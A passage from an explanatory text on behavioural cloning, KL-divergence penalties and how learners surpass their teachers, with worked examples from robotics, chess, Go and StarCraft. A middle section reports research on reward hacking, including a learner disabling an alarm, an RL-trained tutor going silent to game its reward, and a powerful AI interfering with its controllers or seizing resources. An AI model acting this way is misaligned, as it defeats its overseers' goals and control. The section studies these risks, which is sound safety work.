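The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a learner π and a reference policy π_ref in situation o, it is

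KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | o) · log( π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o) )

The formula takes the logarithm of the learner's probability of choosing an action divided by the reference's, then averages this over the actions the learner chooses. The result is 0 if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose the reference chooses action A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A learner that chooses B 45% of the time has a KL of 0.41 nats from the reference, and one that always chooses B has a KL of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. If the learner ever takes an action that the reference never takes, the KL is infinite. But a learner that never chooses B has a KL of only 0.11 nats, so this measure penalises new behaviour heavily but the loss of rare behaviour only slightly.

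The KL divergence between two policies depends on their order. Ordinary cloning minimises KL(teacher ‖ clone), as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models. This divergence grows very large when the clone gives almost no probability to something the teacher did.

### The penalty and its solution

The standard method subtracts the KL from the reward. The learner maximises

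E[R(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets how much each nat costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Add a constant λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to π(a), and set the result to zero:

R(a) − β( log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

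So each action starts with its reference probability, gets multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and is then rescaled. If A earns 0 and B earns 1 in the example above, the solution is:

| β | Factor for B, exp(1/β) | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

If an action has a reference probability of zero, its probability stays at zero no matter how much reward it would earn. This is another reason to want the action coverage described in the previous section.

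*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference is the prior belief about how to act and the reward is the evidence.

Typical values of β are small. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a range of 0.001 to 0.05 for language models whose reward comes from human feedback. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) mentions 0.04 as a common value when a program checks the answers. If the KL covers a whole answer, a β of 0.04 multiplies the probability of an answer that earns 1 by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, before rescaling. An answer that the clone would write once in a billion tries could then become the usual one. In practice, the learner would never come across that answer, and training stops long before reaching the exact solution. At these settings, the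 limits of the search probably keep the learner close as much as the penalty does.

The exact solution also preserves variety, because two answers with the same reward keep their relative frequencies. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network can't represent the exact solution, a small β can push it towards repeating a few valid answers.

An engineer can also set a target distance and adjust β to reach it. Lambert describes how the first project to train language models on human feedback did this. β rose by up to 2% per update when the measured KL was above the target, and fell by up to 2% when it was below. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended up at about the same distance, which made them easier to compare. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or use none.

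### Other ways to limit the learner

**A penalty that fades** protects the clone's behaviour early in training, when the learner's updates are least reliable, and eventually lets the learner move any distance from it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) applies this to a language model that turns questions into database queries. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and then 0. Without a penalty, the model's entropy, a measure of the variety in its output, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy levelled off. With the fading penalty, accuracy kept improving well past that point.

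**A continuing imitation loss** penalises the learner for departing from the teacher's action, usually in proportion to the squared distance between their actions. If the critic estimates a gain of g for every extra degree of steering, and the loss is α times the squared distance, the learner settles g/(2α) degrees from the teacher. With g = 0.4 and α = 0.1, that is 2 degrees. The loss sets no fixed limit on the distance, so if the critic wrongly estimates a gain ten times as large, the learner settles 20 degrees away.

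**A small correction to a frozen clone** does have a fixed limit. The clone's weights never change, and a second network adds an adjustment to each action. If the adjustment can't exceed 1 degree, an error in the critic can't move the steering more than 1 degree from the clone's output. The learner can take actions the clone never would, but only nearby ones. It can't switch from passing a tree on the right to passing it on the left unless the clone sometimes steers left. Small corrections can also add up over a run, so an extra millimetre in the same direction at each of 100 steps moves a robot hand an extra 10 centimetres.

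**Choosing among the clone's own proposals** is stricter in one way, since the learner can only do what the clone might have done. The clone suggests several actions, and the robot carries out one of them based on the critic's estimates, as in the tests of posterior cloning. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) used 32 or 64 suggestions, depending on the task. With 32, an action that the clone takes 10% of the time is among the suggestions in 97% of decisions, and one it takes 0.1% of the time is among them in about 3%. A rare action can therefore become at most 32 times as common.

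The last two methods suit a clone that is nearly right or often has a good action among its suggestions. If the clone is worse than that, a penalty or an imitation loss gives the learner more freedom to act differently from it.

### Copying without the teacher's data

An imitation loss keeps the learner near the teacher only while it is computed on the teacher's actions. Teams sometimes have to delete their recordings of the teacher because of storage limits, privacy or licensing. Islam and colleagues studied what happens if training then continues with the same loss on data the learner collects.

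In one experiment, three kinds of learner were pretrained on recorded data. The data was then deleted, and each learner got a million steps of practice on 35 simulated tasks. Each learner included a flow-matching clone, which in one version kept training on the new data and in the other stayed frozen while the critic and any separate actor kept learning. Freezing the clone gave better results overall for all three learners.

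One of the three, FQL, trains a fast actor to raise the critic's estimates while staying near the clone's actions. Its final success rates show how large the effect can be:

| | Clone keeps training | Clone frozen | Clone frozen, actor not pulled towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging two cubes | 0% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot playing soccer | 0% | 30.3% | 0% |

The soccer figure has a reported margin of error of about 20 points. The last column matters as much as the first, because a frozen clone helps only if something connects it to the robot's actions.

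Continued imitation erased the original behaviour. Within 100,000 steps, the clone's error on held-out recordings from the deleted data rose sharply. Islam and colleagues describe a loop in which the clone copies the learner's narrow early experience and its actions become less varied, so the critic receives less varied data and gets worse at distinguishing good situations from bad ones. Making the imitation loss ten times weaker or stronger didn't prevent the collapse. A longer version of Zhou and colleagues' warm-up, which started with 25,000 steps of data from the pretrained controller, did prevent it, but freezing still gave much better results.

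The timing of the freeze also matters. In another test on the same two tasks, freezing the clone immediately gave success rates of 85% and 71%. Freezing it after 200,000 steps gave 71% and 49%, and never freezing it gave 40% and 19%.

Freezing was not enough when the clone could represent only a single bell curve of actions. That fits the loop, since the critic then has few distinct actions to choose from. Freezing worked with recordings from six human operators and with poor recordings, where the learner improved on its starting level. All the tests were in simulation, with three runs per task, and the machine stayed the same between pretraining and practice. Islam and colleagues note that a frozen clone might eventually have to adapt if its surroundings changed a lot.

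### Whether a human imitator is a safe reference

Faulty rewards are a more serious worry with a powerful AI system than with a hidden socket. A system that is good enough at raising its reward might interfere with the people who control it. Keeping its behavior close to an imitation of humans looks like a natural safeguard.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the imitator itself is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation, and training pushes it to be a good one. Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments. One, which they attribute to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires some part of the network to decide what to compute, and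 that this part might pursue accuracy as a goal and seize resources to achieve it. They reply that the part's decisions have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of those decisions' effects would therefore leave out the outside world, so the part would have no reason to act there.

Their basic argument has a gap, because nobody has recorded what people do when they suddenly acquire total power. An accurate imitation of a person in that position might not be reassuring. The argument is stronger for an imitator whose abilities and circumstances stay within the ordinary human range.

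Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reinforcement learner can stay close to an imitator of humans and still be far from the humans. Hutter is an author of both papers, which are compatible because the second is about a learner that searches for the imitator's mistakes.

Part of the problem is the direction of the KL. Suppose a person never disables an alarm, and the clone does so with probability 0.01. Then KL(person ‖ clone) is only 0.01, so the cloning was excellent. If a learner disables the alarm 10% of the time, KL(learner ‖ clone) is only 0.14, but KL(learner ‖ person) is infinite.

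The full argument has five premises:

1. The reward is imperfect, so a policy that earns close to the maximum is likely to be bad.
2. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out every action that the human would never take, because it has no data about that situation.
3. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common if they earn reward.
4. Policies that earn nearly the maximum are simple to describe.
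5. A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the human's actions and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts the human well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximising the reward. The recordings can't reduce the longer program's weight relative to the shorter one's, because they don't contain the event. If the switch adds 20 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the shorter one's weight, and a learner can follow it after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 × log 2 ≈ 14 nats.

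That penalty doesn't grow with the time the learner spends misbehaving afterwards. More human data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly.

### The silent teacher

To look for the effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of it to write the teacher's lines, with a reward based on how positive another program rated the student's replies. They first tried a fixed penalty on each token but couldn't tune it. The reward outweighed a weak penalty once the learner found a good strategy, and a strong penalty kept it from starting to learn. So they built a network that couldn't exceed a total KL of 10 or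 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added little KL. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently. In longer conversations, the share of empty lines stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the KL per token was lower. GPT-3.5 preferred the teacher played by the original Mixtral to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

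A learner that always does something the reference does once in 22,026 conversations is 10 nats away from the reference. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall silent like this less often than that, which would put the learner further from real teachers than from the clone, but they didn't measure how often teachers do it. Web text contains many broken transcripts, so Mixtral's tendency to continue a silence may be partly accurate imitation of its data.

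The experiment supports the premises about imitators and about reinforcement learning exploiting them. It doesn't test the premise that nearly optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The resulting behavior was also rude but not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show exactly the failure they predict.

One reply is that the reward has to extend to new situations too. If past rewards can show what would earn reward in a new situation, past behaviour may also show what is normal there. But people can often recognise a good result even when they can't say in advance which steps towards it are normal, so rewards may extend further than behaviour does. A commenter in the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* raises a different doubt. The commenter suspects that the penalty mostly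 keeps individual sentences natural, and that a model could still exploit its reward through a long plan written in ordinary prose.

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1 to braking, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0 to accelerating, the imitator brakes with probability 0.8, never accelerates, and asks the human for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. As long as the true model of the human is in the set, a learner within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the human. Cohen and Hutter (2022) report in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that requests for help quickly become rarer.

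Nobody can compute this imitator exactly. Several networks trained on the same data could approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that approximation where a mistake could be catastrophic. The remedy also conflicts with posterior cloning, which deliberately keeps actions possible even if they don't appear in the data. Those actions are useful when the reward is reliable, but the learner can use them to exploit a reward that isn't.

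A second difficulty, unrelated to imitation, is that a limit tight enough to stop a learner exploiting the reward can also stop it improving. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested learners held close to a known safe policy and found that this often happened when the best policy was far from the safe one. In those cases, no single setting prevented exploitation while still allowing improvement.

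### How language-model developers use the penalty now

Cohen and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2024 paper that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty. That is no longer true, and whether developers use one now depends largely on where the reward comes from.

Most methods still include a penalty when the reward comes from a network trained on human preferences, according to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025). Such a network is accurate mainly for text similar to its training data. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the learner close to text the network can score accurately, but also limits what the learner can learn. The penalty may be unnecessary with a more cautious reward network. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a learner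 trained without the penalty exploited an ordinary reward network. When the reward network had learned to give low scores to unfamiliar answers, training without the penalty worked better than training with it.

If a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, many developers set β to 0. Lambert's *Q&A 3* lists DAPO, Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples from 2025, while DeepSeek-R1 kept a penalty. ProRL, also from 2025, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a more recent version of the learner. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, says its developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the reports on Moonshot's Kimi models, up to K3, include no penalty either. He also writes that when he and his colleagues trained a model to use a computer terminal, a small penalty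 made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

A checkable reward is harder to exploit, but still exploitable. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning also tends to keep a model fairly close to its starting point, because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Lambert cites a navigation experiment that trained a model on directions such as "north" and tested it on directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, whereas further cloning lowered it to 1.3%.

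Some recent evidence supports keeping a penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026) used recorded steps to train models to operate graphical interfaces. Without a penalty, the models' outputs became much less varied, and scores on recorded steps were a poorer guide to success in live use, which matters when live tests are expensive.

Many developers now control a different distance, the one between the probabilities that the text-generating software and the training software give the same token. These can differ slightly, and over a long task the differences can make training unstable. *GLM-5* describes discarding tokens for which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. This limits the mismatch within each update but doesn't stop the model from moving far from the original clone over many updates.

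Forgetting therefore still needs a remedy. GLM-5's developers use on-policy distillation at the end, with the final models from earlier stages as teachers. This can restore a skill the model has lost, but if one of the teachers had already learned to exploit the reward, distillation wouldn't remove that behavior.

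## Surpassing the teacher by imitation alone

A clone trained without rewards sometimes does better than the person it copied. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) calls this a common point of confusion, because an imitator isn't generally meant to find better solutions than its expert. Some of the confusion comes from the word "surpass".

Suppose three people each try to plug in a charger 100 times and succeed 50, 60 and 70 times. A clone of all three beats the average teacher but not the best one if it succeeds 65 times, and beats all of them if it succeeds 80 times. It might also move more steadily or finish sooner than its teachers without succeeding more often.

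A clone can easily decide faster than a person, as the aerospace-plane clone did after training in a slowed-down simulation. Finishing a physical task sooner is harder. If a robot replays recorded movements at twice the speed, the accelerations are four times as large, and a full cup may spill. The robot also meets situations that the recordings don't contain.

### The clean-up effect

Michie and R. A. Chambers pointed out in 1969 that a clone could be steadier than its teacher. Their pole-balancing program, BOXES, divided situations into boxes and accumulated the human's decisions in each. When it ran alone, it always made the push that this record favoured. A person's pushes vary even in the same situation, and one wrong push can drop the pole. The program could therefore outperform a fairly poor player because the player's errors were "averaged out", a phrase Michie quotes in *Problem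 Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*.

Michie, Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie described this "clean-up effect" in pole balancing in 1990, and the "Learning to Fly" clones showed it too. Bain and Sammut explain that a pilot's log contains many spurious actions, caused by inconsistency or correcting for a lapse of attention. Pruning the decision trees seems to have removed the effects of these actions. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) describes clones of 72 piloting behaviours that flew a simulated F-16 fighter "under tighter control" than the human they copied.

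Michie later wrote that clones had surpassed their originals in all four areas studied: pole balancing, flying, crane operation and telephone-line scheduling. Bratko says more cautiously that this happened "occasionally". Neither gives the proportion of clones that did so. Pruning doesn't always make a clone steadier, since Zalar's heavily pruned clone switched its force far more often than he did.

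In 1995, the year after the F-16 report, Camacho and Michie published the note "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction" in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 16, No. 2). Camacho and Brazdil (2001) wrote that the flight experiments of 1992 and 1994 had produced complex controllers that lacked robustness. A clone could thus fly more tightly than the pilot in familiar conditions but fail in other conditions that the pilot would have handled.

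Being steadier can even make a clone worse at its task. Michie describes a pole-balancing test scored mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track in a set time. The clone, which had not been given the goal of crossing the middle, stayed near it as the expert did but balanced the pole more accurately. It made fewer errors that needed correcting, so the cart rarely crossed the middle and the clone scored poorly.

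### When the most common action is the right one

Suppose a teacher chooses between two pushes and picks the wrong one 30% of the time, at random. With enough recordings of each situation, about 70% show the right push, so a clone that always picks the most common push is always right. If the teacher instead picks the wrong push 60% of the time, the clone is always wrong, which is worse than the teacher, who is right 40% of the time.

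Relatively few recordings can be enough. At a 30% error rate, the wrong push outnumbers the right one in 7.8% of situations when each has 11 recordings. With 51 recordings each, this falls to about 0.1%.

It also matters whether the mistakes are all the same. Suppose there are seven possible actions, and the teacher takes the right one 40% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The teacher is usually wrong, but the most common action is still right. If the teacher's error rate is η, and the most popular mistake makes up a fraction ρ of the errors, the right action is the most common when

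1 − η > ηρ

If every error is the same mistake, ρ = 1 and the error rate must be below 50%. If no mistake makes up more than a tenth of the errors, the rate can be as high as 90%. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* uses an equivalent condition to guarantee that a learner can recover the right behaviour from an unreliable teacher it can query.

A clone that picks actions at random according to its learned probabilities will push the wrong way 30% of the time, as its teacher does. Engineers control this with a *temperature* τ. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 changes nothing, 0.5 raises the chance of the right push to 84%, and 0.1 raises it to 99.98%.

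A clone trained by regression averages the demonstrated actions. This cancels a tremor that goes left as often as right, but when half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the clone steers into the tree.

### Chess clones that beat the players they copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a clone of several teachers can beat the best of them. They assume that each of k teachers is equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation, and that the clone has unlimited data. The clone's probabilities are then the average of the teachers' probabilities, and so its expected reward is the average of their rewards:

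R(clone) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

At a temperature of 1, the clone's performance is an average of the teachers' performance, so it can't beat the best teacher. At low temperatures, it beats the best teacher if always taking the teachers' most common action would.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition holds for a single teacher who acts perfectly except for some completely random choices. It also holds for specialists who are perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere, if the test covers more than one area. For example, suppose three specialists each cover a different third of the questions, and every question has ten possible answers. Averaged over the three specialists, the right answer to any question has a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40%, and each wrong answer has about 7%. Each specialist gets 40% of the whole test right, but a clone that gives their most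 common answer gets everything right.

To test the theory, they trained networks with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict the text of a game without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although the paper also gives a figure nearer 1450 for the first. A 450-point lead over a 1000-rated player corresponds to an expected score of about 93%. At a temperature of 1, neither network exceeded its teachers' maximum rating.

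The comparison with the human players is indirect. Each network's rating comes from 300 games against Stockfish, and Zhang and colleagues had rated Stockfish through games against networks that imitate people. Ratings from different pools of opponents can differ by hundreds of points, as they did for Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable because the opponents were the same.

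The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the weakest network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 39.95%. In some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

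The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the stronger players' moves were less varied, as this explanation predicts. But the evidence is only a pattern across three sets of games, and it leaves out most middle-game positions because they occur too rarely to compare.

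The chess results seem to conflict with the older control experiments, where the best clones in all four areas came from a single person's recordings, according to Michie. The likely reason is that chess players in the same position are looking for the same good move, whereas two pilots can hold altitude with different controls. A clone trained on both pilots that takes the most common setting of each control may correct the altitude twice or not at all.

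### Teachers who know different things

Teachers often make the same mistakes, because people without expert knowledge tend to have the same misconceptions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a clone can still beat every teacher if the teachers write mostly about what they know.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 20% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 55%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text in the training data and the cryptographer wrote 90% of the rest, a clone that copies the mixture scores

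0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%

It does this even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when every teacher is equally likely to answer every question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer had written equally about both subjects, the clone would score only 55%. Similarly, a clone of two drivers, one recorded only on ice and the other only on motorways, could be a better all-round driver than either without being better than the ice driver on ice.

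Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas with invented facts about fictional people and places, so the language models couldn't already know the answers. When the simulated teachers' mistakes were independent, a clone of 100 teachers who each knew only 20% of the facts answered over 80% correctly at a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the clone was about as accurate as one teacher. In a separate experiment, the teachers were specialists. With enough teachers who wrote mainly about their own subjects, clones became almost perfect even when each teacher knew only 1% of the facts.

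A harder test required combining two facts when no single teacher knew both. For example, one teacher might know who Mira works for and another where that company is based, and the clone had to say where Mira's employer is based. After training on 80,000 combined facts that individual teachers did know, a clone answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for simple guesses based on which names and relations occur together. More varied wording raised the clone's score to 37%. When the clone wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly.

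These answers are new in the sense that no teacher could have given them, although the data contained all the necessary facts. The experiments involve facts rather than control, so they don't show how well a robot clone would combine movements from different people.

### When the mistakes spoil the recordings

The averaging argument assumes plenty of recordings of every situation that matters. In a long task, an unreliable teacher may not provide them. If the teacher has a 20% chance of an error at each of 31 steps, the proportion of runs with no errors is

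0.8³¹ ≈ 0.001

If runs never recover after an error, only about one recording in a thousand shows how to finish the task correctly. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to match the teacher's error-free behavior grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner knows exactly how the errors arise.

Querying the same unreliable teacher in the situations the clone itself reaches avoids the exponential growth. In the paper's method, NAIL, the clone always writes its most likely next token instead of sampling one, as it would in the usual on-policy distillation. The clone therefore strays less often, and the teacher's answers cover the later steps of a correct run.

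In one experiment, small language models had to add 31 numbers step by step and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 7. The teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and everything after its first error was random. Ordinary cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful after more than a million interactions, while NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

In another, the teacher was a language model that solved 59.89% of a set of school mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 4 it solved none, but one version of NAIL still trained a smaller model to solve some. The smaller model thus surpassed its teacher without any reward. However, a high temperature makes a model's probabilities more even without changing their order, so training could still recover which tokens the teacher gave the highest probabilities.

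### Choosing and ranking the demonstrations

Another way to beat the teacher's average is *filtered cloning*, which copies only the best runs. Suppose a robot operator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and succeeds in 80% of those runs, but succeeds in only 20% of the runs on the right. In 100 runs, the operator succeeds 40 times on the left and 10 times on the right. A clone trained on those 50 successes goes left 80% of the time and succeeds in 68% of its runs, compared with the operator's 50%. If the clone always takes the route that is more common among the successes, it succeeds in 80%.

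The clone learns without trial and error, but someone has to label each run as a success or a failure. That label is a reward of 1 or 0, so the data contain more than the teacher's actions.

Filtering can also keep runs that scored well by luck. Suppose one route always scores 6, while another scores 10 once in ten runs and 0 otherwise. If the engineer keeps only runs that score above 8, every remaining run takes the risky route, so the clone learns to take it and scores 1 on average. When scores depend on chance, comparing the average result of each choice is safer than keeping the highest-scoring runs.

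An engineer can keep all the runs, give the network each run's score as an input during training, and later ask for a high score. This method also uses the recorded scores as a reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that Decision Transformer, a 2021 model of this kind, can outperform the best run in its data when asked for a higher score.

T-REX needs only a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train a network to give each observation a reward. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards the network gives to two runs, it predicts that run j is the better one with probability

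exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the ranking. It mostly uses short pieces of runs, which provide more examples. Reinforcement learning then trains a controller to increase the learned reward. If a walking robot's ranked runs cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, a reward for distance fits the ranking, and a controller trained on that reward may walk the robot 10 metres.

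Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations of each, recorded at different stages of another program's training. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. The comparison included a cloning method that had to infer the teacher's actions from the screen images, and it scored below the average demonstration in all eight. Four of the games show how much the results varied:

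| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

More than one reward can fit the same ranking, and the network may learn the wrong one. In Pong, it learned to favour long games without a clear winner or loser. The main results used rankings based on the games' true scores. When paid workers compared videos instead, they ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX surpassed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

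A follow-up method, D-REX, produces the ranking automatically. It clones the teacher, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This assumption replaces a person's judgment of the runs, and the resulting reward is misleading if the noise doesn't make the clone worse. Like T-REX, D-REX then uses reinforcement learning, so neither method surpasses the teacher by imitation alone.

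The same is true of the imitation method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), which beat its teachers on Atari games and simulated robots. The learner gets a bonus for trying uncertain actions and for exploring situations away from the demonstrations, so its gains depend on acting and exploring as well as on the recordings.

### A better action that no teacher took

While practising Q*bert, T-REX's learner found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the playing area. None of the demonstrations contained this trick. The learned reward predicted high scores poorly in this game, so the ranking doesn't fully explain the discovery.

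A clone cannot learn a skill from recordings that don't contain it. Low-temperature sampling only makes an already favoured action more common, and filtering only selects among recorded runs. Zhang and colleagues say that their chess results offer no evidence that a clone can devise solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues also leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework.

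More recordings of the same behaviour wouldn't help. If every driver brakes before a bend, the recordings don't show whether the car could have taken it safely without braking. To find out, somebody has to test the car at a higher speed or use a model that predicts what would happen.

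## Surpassing the teacher with reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner can take the bend faster and learn from what happens, so it can discover actions that none of its teachers took, although it may fail many times first. The clearest evidence comes from games, where failure does no damage and the rules determine who won.

### Go with and without human games

To build the Go program AlphaGo, Google's AI company DeepMind first trained a network to predict expert players' moves. It then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the winner's moves. The reinforced network beat the original network, which only imitated experts, in more than 80% of games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, which combined its networks with a search through possible continuations, beat the champion Lee Sedol.

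Inside that search, however, the clone was a better source of moves to consider than the reinforced network, even though the reinforced network was the stronger player. DeepMind's explanation was that people look at several promising moves, while the reinforced network had concentrated on one. The stronger Minecraft clone was likewise not the more useful starting point.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and started with only the rules. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that it beat the original AlphaGo 100 to 0 after three days of training and came up with new moves. A random start works in Go because every game has a winner, so even two random players produce something to learn from. AlphaGo Zero also had a kind of teacher, because it searched ahead before each move and trained its network to predict the move the search chose. The search usually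 chose better moves than the network alone, so the network was copying a slightly stronger player. The search requires an exact simulation of each move's result, which a robot handling a cable doesn't have.

The 100 to 0 score doesn't prove that human games had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind also changed much else. According to Scientific American, AlphaGo Zero used one network and four specialised processors, while the version that beat Lee used several networks and 48 processors. For a closer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human moves. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. Agreement with the teacher is therefore a poor measure of strength once a learner can surpass the teacher. The experiment compared cloning alone with reinforcement learning alone, so it doesn't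 show whether a learner that starts from a clone ends up weaker than one that starts at random.

### StarCraft and the value of a human start

DeepMind's next major game, StarCraft II, is a better test of the starting point. Players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time, and they can't see everything the opponent does. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues count about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They illustrate why random exploration fails with a player who has learned to fight with ground units. That player will do worse when it first switches to aircraft, and is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well.

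Their program, AlphaStar, therefore began as a clone of human players. DeepMind (2019) reported that an early version of the clone beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. A later version had an average rating of 3,699 on the official online ladder, above 84% of ranked players. AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days against a league of opponents, some of which were trained specifically to find its weaknesses. The three final versions, one for each of the game's races, reached ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players.

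AlphaStar used human games throughout this training. It paid a penalty for departing from the clone, and in some games it received a human strategy, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and a reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of each use in a smaller experiment with one map and one race:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
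| Reinforcement learning from the clone's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the clone | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's "Very Easy" opponent has 418, so the learner without human games had barely learned to play. Reinforcement learning that started from the clone's weights, without the penalty, added only 84 points to the clone's rating, enough to win about 62% of games against it. Including the penalty added another 380 points, so most of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on continuing to use the clone as a guide.

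A penalty can still limit the learner once the learner outperforms its teacher. The experiment doesn't show when that happens, because Vinyals and colleagues stopped each run after ten billion steps, and a learner trained without human games might have caught up eventually. But at 50 decisions a second, ten billion steps would take a robot more than six years, which is far more practice than any robot gets.

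### A robot that labels its own actions

The American company Physical Intelligence has published two of the most detailed accounts of robots improving on policies cloned from demonstrations. Its post on π*0.6 (2025) explains that with demonstrations alone, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time and at a person's pace.

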